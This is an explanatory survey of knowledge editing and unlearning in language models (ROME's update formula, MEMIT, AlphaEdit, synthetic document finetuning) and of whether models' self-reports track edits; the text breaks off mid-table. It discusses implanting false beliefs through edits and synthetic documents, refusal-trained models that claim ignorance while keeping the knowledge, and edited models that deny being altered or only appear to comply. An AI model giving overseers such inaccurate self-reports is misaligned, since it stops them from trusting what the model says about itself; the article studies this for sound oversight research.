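# Do language models' reports about their own knowledge track edits to their weights?

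## How are facts changed in a model's weights, and what can the model report about them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which hold a lot of factual knowledge. A trained model can continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" without looking anything up. Some of this knowledge is wrong or becomes outdated, and developers would rather the model did not have some of it. Retraining from scratch is too expensive to be a routine fix, so researchers have developed ways to alter a finished model directly. A knowledge edit is a change to a model's weights meant to alter one or a few facts and leave the rest alone. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses some chosen knowledge, called the forget set, and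 keeps everything else.

Models can also report on themselves when a user asks how sure the model is, why it gave an answer, or whether it knows anything about a topic. These self-reports are hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody has an independent record of what the model knows. An edit supplies part of that record. The researcher knows which fact the edit targeted and which weights changed, and can compare the model's statements before and after.

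The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French film actress, was French, but an edit can make a model give English instead. This example comes from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for testing edits with false statements and described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) defines an edit as successful if a prompt naming the subject and the relation now retrieves the new object instead of the old one.

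### A layer as a store of facts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP first uses a matrix and a simple nonlinear function to turn the vector into a longer one. A second matrix, W, then turns the longer vector into an update, which the model adds to the token's vector.

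Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a lookup table that takes a key vector, k, and returns a value vector, Wk. Suppose the prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". By the last token of her name, the early layers have combined the pieces of the name into one vector. This produces a key that stands for Darrieux, and W returns a value that carries facts about her, including that her mother tongue is French. Attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Unlike the entries in an ordinary table, the entries in W all share the same numbers, so a key similar to Darrieux's retrieves a value similar to hers.

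The evidence for this account comes mostly from causal tracing, an experiment that adds noise to a model's input and then restores its internal states one by one. Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. When they tested MLPs and attention separately, the effect at that token peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs, compared with 1.6 for attention.

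Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, cite the objection that MLP neurons can show interpretable patterns without storing knowledge in any conventional sense. They also found that methods for locating facts tend to pick out the areas that deal with the entity rather than the whole fact. The key-value picture is probably best treated as an approximation, accurate enough for computing edits that change a model's answers.

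### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method, expresses this picture as a formula. It edits one matrix in one middle layer in three steps.

The first step is to compute the key. The researchers run text containing the subject's name through the model and record the vector that enters W at the name's last token. Because the preceding words affect that vector, the researchers average it over a small set of texts with random openings before the name.

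Next, without changing any weights, an optimiser searches for the value, a vector v that makes the model complete the prompt with "English" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty term discourages v from changing how the model completes "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still treats her as the same kind of thing.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

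W is the matrix before the edit and W′ is the matrix after it. k is the subject's key, and v is the new value. C summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a matrix with those keys as its columns, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns columns into rows. The numerator, v − Wk, is the difference between the value the researcher wants and the one the layer currently returns. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v. Λ is therefore a vector, the scaled error.

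The formula solves a least-squares problem. The derivation assumes that training left W as the best fit between the old keys K and their values V, so WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying W′k = v exactly. Adding that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the equation for W leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update.

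In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. Darrieux's key is k = (1, 0), and the value for English is v = (0, 1).

- Before the edit Wk = (1, 0), so the error v − Wk is (−1, 1).
- The denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1).
- The change Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Adding it to the identity gives W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

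The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends the key (0, 1) to (0, 1), so a subject with that key keeps its old value.

The edit doesn't change the second subject's value because its key is at right angles to Darrieux's. Suppose another French speaker has the key (0.6, 0.8). W returns (0.6, 0.8) for that person, while W′ returns (0, 1.4). The value has moved by 0.6 times Λ, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys, so the edit to Darrieux has also moved this person's value toward English.

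C is meant to limit this damage by steering the change away from directions that many keys use. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so that ordinary keys use the first axis more heavily, and the edited key is (1, 1). The edit then moves a subject whose key is (1, 0) by 0.2 of the error, and one whose key is (0, 1) by 0.8. If C were the identity, each would move by half the error.

An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" is a separate association from its reverse, so changing both takes two edits. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) still describes this limitation in ordinary left-to-right models, where near-copies of the edited prompt retrieve the edited fact, but paraphrases and reverse questions don't do so reliably.

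### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. To do so, MEMIT gives up ROME's exact constraint and fits the new values by least squares too, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. The method in *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the change onto the null space of the keys to be preserved, the directions that none of those keys use, so that in principle their values do not change.

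The two 2022 methods are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied a long series of sequential edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After the last edit, MEMIT and a stabilised version of ROME scored below 8% even on the exact prompts used for the edits.

AlphaEdit is still a common reference point, and replications have clarified its limits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main results on the original models and found it stable up to 3,000 successive edits, but performance degraded after about 5,000. Its advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. Results can also depend heavily on the text sample used to compute C. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit drove Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores to near zero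 when C came from Wikipedia text, while an alternative sample kept them near their starting level.

Most current editors are designed for long streams of edits. UltraEdit and RLEdit both rescale the quantities used to compute each update, using running averages over all the edits so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, tested both editors over 20,000 edits and found that removing the rescaling made performance collapse immediately. Their own editor, StableEdit, strengthens the rescaling. Jung and colleagues' GLIME instead trains the model on each new fact together with a few old ones and examples of generally good responses.

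Older editors still matter for the study of self-reports because experimenters used them. *Has this Fact been Edited?*, for example, uses ROME, MEMIT and two other editors on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A finding about a ROME edit in a 2021 model may not hold for a StableEdit edit in a 2026 model.

### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true, rather than writing the claim into a chosen layer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. One such claim is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), drafts specific ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000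 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and use the mix to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main weights stay fixed. They begin each synthetic document with a marker that they exclude from the training loss. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

For Darrieux, the documents might be obituaries, interviews and film histories that mention her English-speaking childhood. These teach the model more than a single completed sentence would, and give it material for answering follow-up questions. The technique is also used for purposes other than teaching false facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents that discuss the specification for the model's own conduct, before the usual alignment training.

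### Three ways to unlearn

Editing replaces one answer with another, whereas unlearning has to remove an answer, and the main families of unlearning methods differ in what they put in its place.

Refusal training is the simplest approach. Developers finetune the model on questions about the forget set, paired with replies such as "I don't know" or "I can't help with that". This teaches the model to give those replies, but may leave the underlying association intact. If the model later says it doesn't know, that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it was trained to say so.

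Other methods scramble the model's internal features. They train the model so that, at a chosen layer, text from the forget set produces activations close to a random vector. A second term in the loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the topic. These methods do not train the model to say that it does not know.

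Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable rather than more. It has no natural stopping point, because a text can always become less probable, and running it too long damages the model's language in general. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want the model to keep. Plain gradient ascent also doesn't specify what the model should say in place of the forgotten text.

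### How researchers test an edit

Three tests are standard, under slightly varying names. The record for Darrieux, which *CollabEdit* (2024) reprints, contains prompts for each.

Efficacy tests use the edited prompt itself, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Generalisation tests use other wordings, which CounterFact makes harder by putting an irrelevant sentence in front. One of these paraphrases ends "Danielle Darrieux, a native". Specificity (or locality) tests use facts that should stay the same. Here the prompts are about other French speakers, including Léon Blum, Montesquieu and François Bayrou, whose keys are likely to overlap with Darrieux's.

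An editing method can do well on one test and badly on another. On CounterFact, ordinary finetuning of a single layer in GPT-2 XL scored 100% on efficacy and 87.9% on paraphrases, but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects. ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% on the same tests. The unedited model scored 78.1% on neighbouring subjects, so ROME lowered that score by only 2.7 points.

To succeed on CounterFact, though, an edit only has to make "English" more probable than "French" as the next token. A model that gave English 2% and French 1% would pass, but it might still write something else. Other evaluations feed the model the earlier words of the correct answer and check whether it predicts the next one. Jung and colleagues show that this inflates scores. AlphaEdit scored 91% on edited prompts under that procedure but 60% when the model had to generate the answer unaided, and their own editor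 dropped from 94% to 83%.

Researchers also look at the free text an edited model writes, which shows what else the edit changed. *SWEA* (2024) gives continuations of "Danielle Darrieux was born in" from edited versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After a MEMIT edit the model wrote "London, England", and after a ROME edit it wrote a string of stray characters. With GRACE, a method that keeps its edits in an added module and leaves the original weights unchanged, the answer was still France. The edit request mentioned only her mother tongue, so London was the model's guess. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

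These tests all measure whether the model produces the right word, and none includes a self-report. An edited model can pass them and still fail when someone asks it to assess the new fact. Jung and colleagues come closest to testing self-report, with a multiple-choice test that offers the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated one and "uncertain". But the score measures whether the model can use the edited fact, and "uncertain" counts as a wrong answer.

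### What one could ask the model

For the Darrieux edit, an overseer could ask for at least six things.

- The answer: "What was Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?"
- A true/false judgement: "Is it true that her mother tongue was English?"
- Confidence: "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" The number the model gives is its stated confidence, which need not agree with the token probability it assigns to "English".
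- An explanation: "What makes you think so?"
- An admission of ignorance, in reply to "Do you know what her mother tongue was?" This matters most after unlearning, when "no" may be the accurate reply.
- A report of change: "Has anyone altered what you know about Darrieux, and if so, how?"

The answer is a statement about Darrieux, and it is the only item on the list that ROME optimises directly. The others could change with it, just as a person who comes to believe something will usually also call it true and give reasons for it. But they will change with it only if other parts of the model use the edited value when producing a judgement, a number or a reason, and whether this happens has to be tested experimentally.

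The report of change differs from the others because the edited model contains W′ but no copy of W. Someone who has both sets of weights can see the edit by comparing them, since W′ − W is the matrix that the formula added. To report the change correctly without outside help, the model would have to guess or detect some trace that the edit left, such as a clash between English and the other things it still associates with Darrieux.

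## When does a report track an edit?

A report tracks an edit if it changes in the right way after the edit and stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. To test this, a researcher asks the model the same question before and after the edit, in the same words and in a fresh conversation each time. One correct statement from an edited model shows very little. The model might say that someone has altered what it knows about Danielle Darrieux, but it might have said so before the edit too, or might say the same about any actress.

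Testing that last condition takes extra work. Suppose the original model reports 90% confidence that Darrieux's mother tongue was French, and the edited model reports 60% confidence that it was English. This could be a fair report of a half-successful edit. But if an edit about the capital of Peru also lowers confidence about Darrieux's mother tongue to 60%, the drop probably reflects general damage to the model. So the comparison needs at least one more model, with an unrelated edit, and some questions about facts that neither edit targeted.

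### Fact, standing and history

How a report should track an edit depends on what the report is about. Some reports are about the fact itself, such as the edited model's statement that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and the researcher checks these against the edit request. Others are about whether the model knows the answer and how sure it is. The researcher has to check these against the edited model's own behaviour, such as how often it answers "English" over many samples and wordings. For reports about the fact's history ("this was changed"), the researcher has to check the developer's records.

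Because this edit is false, a report can track it and still be badly misleading about Darrieux. If the edited model answers "English" in 95 samples out of 100 and gives its confidence as 95%, the report tracks the edit because the stated confidence matches how often the model gives that answer. A false edit still harms calibration, the match between confidence and the share of correct answers, however well the model describes itself.

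A model's reports can also match an edited fact but not the history of the edit. For example, after an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model might answer "English" when asked about her mother tongue, but "no" when asked whether anyone has altered what it knows about her. Is that "no" an error?

The answer is false, and an overseer who relied on it would be misled. It is less clear whether the answer shows poor self-knowledge, because a model's output depends only on its weights, its prompt and random sampling. If two developers arrived at exactly the same weights, one by editing and the other by training on documents that call Darrieux a native English speaker, both models would answer the question about alteration in the same way, so they couldn't both be right. A real edit is unlikely to produce the same weights as training, and ROME may leave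 many French associations in place elsewhere in the model.

After an edit, a model that treats the new fact as true may retain no trace of the old one. If it then answers "no" when asked whether it has been edited, the answer is false, but it is neither a lie nor a failure of introspection. People, too, often remember a fact without knowing where they learned it. The most defensible reply would be something like "I can't tell, though developers can edit models". That reply would have been just as defensible before the edit, so it doesn't track the edit.

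### What makes a correct report introspective?

A report tracks an edit if it changes to match the edit, however that happens. Whether the report is introspective depends on how the model produces it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspection.

To track an edit, a report must be both accurate and grounded. A grounded report causally depends on the state it describes, so it would have been different if that state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may say so only because its training taught it to. Knowledge edits are a good test of grounding because they deliberately change the internal state while the prompt stays fixed. But they can't establish grounding on their own, because an edit can change several things at once, and the report may depend on one that it doesn't mention.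 *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore looks inside the network for a cause that the report and the behaviour share. In its experiments, faithful self-reports emerged much later in training than the behaviour they described, so a model's behaviour can change without a matching change in its reports.

Lindsey's next criterion, internality, requires that the influence not pass through the model's own output. If a model has just written "English" and then reports that it believes Darrieux was an English speaker, it could have inferred this from the conversation, as any other model could. Each question therefore needs a fresh conversation.

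The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent the state as its own before putting it into words. This is the hardest criterion to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, defend a similar condition. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring anything as a state of itself. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only an accurate description and a causal process linking it to the internal state. For an overseer who wants to know whether someone has edited a model, a reliable rule like the one Singh and colleagues describe would be enough, whether or not it counts as introspection.

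### Rival explanations and their controls

A model's self-report can be correct without tracking an edit. The prompt may give the answer away. For example, the question "Has anyone altered what you know about Darrieux?" hints that someone has. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a similar effect of the prompt on reports about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. After a request for "a crazy sentence", models often reported a high temperature when the real one was low.

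The control is to give the same input to a system without access to the model's internal states. Singh and colleagues did this for an earlier experiment built on CounterFact, the collection that contains the Darrieux record. In that experiment, models had to judge how strongly a stored fact (the capital of France is Paris) competed internally with a false one in the prompt (Rome). Gemma-3-27B correctly placed the strength of the stored fact in one of three bands 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the input vectors for the words "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

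Another possibility is that altering a model's internals pushes it towards "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examined concept-injection experiments, found this in 14 open models. In these experiments, researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it detects one. On average, the added patterns shifted answers to "Is the Earth flat?" towards yes about as much as they shifted answers to the detection question. The matching control for an edited model is to ask it unrelated questions whose answer is no, and questions about facts that nobody edited.

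General knowledge about language models is harder to exclude. Models are trained on a lot of text about how AI systems behave, so they can describe themselves fairly well by describing a typical AI system. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, across nine evaluations and twelve model configurations. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself correlated with its measured behaviour at 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did no worse, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better than either, at 0.35.

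To exclude this explanation, a study must show that the model has privileged access, meaning that it describes itself better than an outside observer with the same evidence can. Much of the dispute about introspection is over who the outside observer should be.

### When behaviour changes, do self-predictions follow?

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), models predicted whether they would answer a factual question correctly before answering it. The study also tested whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model does. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) describes those results, from models at about GPT-3's level, as mixed but generally positive.

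Binder and colleagues made the comparison with another model their main test. They trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", without first running the prompt or reasoning in writing. Each model trained on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The researchers then trained a second model on the first model's examples and compared the two on kinds of task that neither had seen in training.

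Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The self-predictions also partly reflected how likely each behaviour was. The training examples showed only a model's most likely behaviour, not its probability, but Llama's predictions came closer to matching the spread of its actual answers on one task. The average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the other model trained on Llama's behaviour.

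Binder and colleagues then ran the experiment closest to a knowledge edit. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour, including on prompts outside the new training set. The new examples contained only ordinary answers and no questions about what the model would do. If the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", the right prediction for the second character of its answer has changed from "o" to "h", but the new training didn't include that prediction.

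On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5. The result held after correcting for the possibility that further training had simply made the model more predictable.

The self-reports changed when the weights did, mostly in the right direction, although nearly two-thirds of the predictions were still wrong. Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence for introspection because, they argue, another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to shift in the same way. But training on Claude's answers may simply have made some words more likely everywhere, in predictions as well as in answers. The experiment also differs from a knowledge edit because it altered a broad range of behaviour through ordinary training, and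 the model had already been trained to predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues noticed that models lost this skill when trained on more of Claude's answers.

The proposed mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally works out what it would say to the prompt, then reads off a property of that answer. This would explain why models failed to predict the length of a long response or the name of a story's main character, since they can't simulate a whole story before writing the first word. If the proposal is right, the simulation runs on the current weights, so reports about the fact and about the model's confidence could follow an edit automatically, but a report about the history could not.

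### Grammar judgements in 21 open models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected to the choice of outside observer. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because the two models are so different. A fairer observer would be a model nearly identical to the one being predicted. If introspection is real, a model should predict itself better than even that observer can.

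They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, among them copies of one model that differed only in their random starting point. The test material included pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single feature. For each pair they measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two sentences. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its replies. If a model can access its own knowledge of language, its ΔMeta should agree more closely with its own ΔDirect than with a twin's ΔDirect.

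Models answered the questions accurately, so they had understood them, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models agreed with each other somewhat more than dissimilar ones, but once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, comparing a model with itself gave no further advantage. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences, where no correct answer could make the models agree.

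### How both results can hold

The two studies agree about untrained models. Before special training, Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Song and colleagues did no such training, which they give as one possible reason for the different results. The other is that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. That objection is weaker against the experiment with changed behaviour, because it compares a model with its own earlier version and scores only the prompts where the two differ.

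Training cannot be the whole explanation for models' advantage in predicting themselves, because several trained models in 2026 studies did not show it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their behaviour. Both improved, but after training on the other's data, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, and reports that success depended at least as much on general capability. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in to the question "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

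The kind of question seems to matter too. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they had behaved before. They suggest that a model can learn to read off a property of a single answer because the computation that produces the answer contains that property. No single computation contains a rate across many situations, so training can only teach the rate as another fact, which then goes out of date. On this account, a model's answer to "What was Darrieux's mother tongue?" is much more likely to track an edit than its answer to "How often are you wrong about actresses?".

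Some newer evidence favours privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts. The models then accurately reported those amounts, which they could not have got from the prompt or from general knowledge about AI. But the reports may have come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring its processing as it ran.

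For factual knowledge, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, may explain why some tests miss a real advantage. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal states or another model's. The two kinds of classifier performed similarly on full test sets, because models tend to get the same questions right, and they agreed on about 80% of the factual ones. On questions where the two models disagreed, the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A counterfactual edit creates this kind of disagreement, since the edited model now gets wrong a question that other models may get right. But the classifiers read the internal states directly, so the result is evidence that the information exists inside the model and doesn't show whether the model can report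 it.

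## Does an edited model endorse the new fact when asked to judge it?

The Darrieux edit makes a model answer "English" to a question about her mother tongue. If the edit also changed what the model treats as true, the model should say "yes" when an overseer asks "Is it true that her mother tongue was English?"

### Producing an answer and judging one

Judging a given answer only requires a model to choose between two replies, whereas producing an answer requires it to rank each correct token above every other token in its vocabulary. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured both abilities while teaching models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They finetuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten paraphrases of each of 150 facts. Their judging score counted accepting right answers and rejecting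 wrong ones equally, so a model that always said yes would get 50%.

During training, all eight models learned to recognise a cure before they learned to name it.

Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. The new sentences didn't contradict the old answer, so the models weren't trained to reject it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 show a weaker version of this effect. When asked about weekly music charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

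The finetuned models endorsed the new fact but also continued to endorse the old one, so a model's reports can track only part of an edit. Testing only the new fact would have missed this. However, these experiments used ordinary finetuning, and Davidson and colleagues note that evaluations of knowledge editing have almost exclusively tested models on producing answers.

For each model they tested in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 questions it had answered wrongly and used seven methods to correct the answers. They then asked about the same facts in other forms, including yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The unedited models already got some of these right. Placing the correct fact in the prompt clearly raised the average score, but the methods that changed weights, including ROME and MEMIT, raised it only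 slightly or lowered it. GRACE was among the best methods on the original questions but scored below the unedited model on every other form.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They took 1,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard question-answering dataset for editing research, and recorded Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. Each edit replaced the model's answer with the correct one from the dataset. For example, the model named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind. These edits therefore corrected the model's answers, unlike the false edit about Darrieux.

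After editing, the model had to choose between its old answer and the new one. Some versions of the test added "uncertain" as a third option. An illustration of the test shows the instruction "Based on your own memories", but the instruction in the full prompts is to use "the given information and your own knowledge", with the space for information left empty.

| Model | Produced the new answer | Chose the new answer |
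|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Gu and colleagues use the term surface compliance for cases where a model produces the new answer but does not choose it. How common this is depends heavily on the editor. Compared with the unedited model, AlphaEdit raised production by 60 percentage points and choice by 46. RLEdit raised production by 54 points but choice by only 8, and UltraEdit raised them by 40 and 4. If production and choice were measured on the same 1,000 questions, the RLEdit model must have produced the new answer without choosing it on at least 30.6% of them. For AlphaEdit, the share could be anywhere from zero to 20.6%.

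Gu and colleagues do not explain why AlphaEdit does better, but it may be because it edited earlier layers. It changed layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit both changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. An earlier edit leaves more later layers that can use the new value when the model judges the fact. This is only a conjecture, since the three editors also differ in how they compute the change.

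Measuring token probabilities would have missed the problem. In the RLEdit model, the new answer's log-probability was on average 8.17 higher than the old one's, a ratio of about 3,500 to 1, but the model still chose the new answer less than half the time.

AlphaEdit got a better result, but it disturbed the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions more than the other editors did, and the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. Gu and colleagues gave the choice test only on edited facts, so it is unknown whether AlphaEdit also shifted the model's judgements about unedited facts.

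It is also unclear which version of the test produced the choice rates in the table. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model and gave many more "uncertain" replies, yet in these figures both are slightly above it. The two accounts would be consistent if the text describes the three-option version and the figures come from the two-option version. But the same figures accompany a re-editing experiment that counts moves to "uncertain", which suggests they come from the three-option version. If the test had two options, the RLEdit model chose its old answer 58% of the time, but if it had three, some of that 58% would be "uncertain" replies.

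According to the appendix, the pooled experiments used only cases where the model failed to produce the new answer but did choose it. That would make every choice rate 100%, so the appendix's description cannot apply to these results. The large differences between editors are probably real, but the exact percentages need confirmation.

### Adding a passage to the prompt

Gu and colleagues repeated the test with a passage of about 60 words in the prompt. They used four kinds of passage, with these effects on how often the model chose the new answer:

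- A passage supporting the old answer reduced the rate from 79.4% to 5.9% for AlphaEdit, and from 33.7% to 14.0% for the unedited model.
- A passage supporting the new answer raised the rate to 93.5% for AlphaEdit and 88.5% for the unedited model.
- An irrelevant passage, for instance about a Scottish country house, left AlphaEdit at 69.4% but cut the unedited model to 17.6%.
- A passage supporting a third answer, which was not among the options, reduced AlphaEdit to 53.6% and the unedited model to 31.5%.

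RLEdit and UltraEdit stayed within about five points of the unedited model in all four conditions.

The model edited with AlphaEdit mostly kept endorsing the new answer when distracted, but almost stopped when a short text argued for the old answer. Models often defer to text in the prompt, so this alone doesn't show that the edit was shallow. However, when given the same kind of text, the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did.

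The old answers were not always firm beliefs either. Gu and colleagues counted an old answer as a firm belief if Llama repeated it after reading a supporting passage that Llama itself had written. The passage about 14 Irene, an asteroid, describes a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years, so the model had apparently guessed its answer and then repeated the guess.

Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes models more sensitive to passages favouring either answer, even when the edit has failed. The rates above support this for passages that favour the old answer, but not for those that favour the new one, where the unedited model's rate rose by 55 points, more than any edited model's. Their claim that the rate rises more sharply after editing comes from a separate analysis of only the cases of surface compliance. In those cases the model had by definition not chosen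 the new answer, so its rate had more room to rise.

### Editing the same facts three times

Facts can change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts in three rounds. The first round installed the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the correct ones. After each round, they measured how often the model chose the answer that round had installed when the prompt contained no passage.

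Reinstalling the correct answers did not bring any of the three editors back to its first-round rate. AlphaEdit's rate fell from 79.4% to 56.6%, then rose to 56.8%. RLEdit's fell from 41.9% to 8.4%, then rose to 27.8%, which is below the unedited model's 33.7%. UltraEdit's fell from 37.3% to 8.0%, then rose to 34.2%.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to residues of earlier edits that conflict with later ones. General damage from 3,000 edits could have the same effect, and the experiment has no control with 2,000 unrelated edits in between. The fall in the second round could also have occurred simply because its targets were false. An unedited model would probably choose a false answer less often than a true one, but the paper gives no unedited rate for the false answers. It also doesn't report how often the models produced the target after the second and third rounds, so the gap between producing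 and choosing is known only for the first.

### True or false?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested judgement without showing the model its old answer. They joined each edit's prompt to its new answer to form a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model to reply with only "True" or "False". They applied 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, using nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit on three of the datasets. Each cell shows the percentage of new answers the model produced, followed by its accuracy on the true/false test.

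| Editor and model | CounterFact | ZsRE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Llama | 95.6 / 76.5 | 94.2 / 70.9 | 65.4 / 65.8 |
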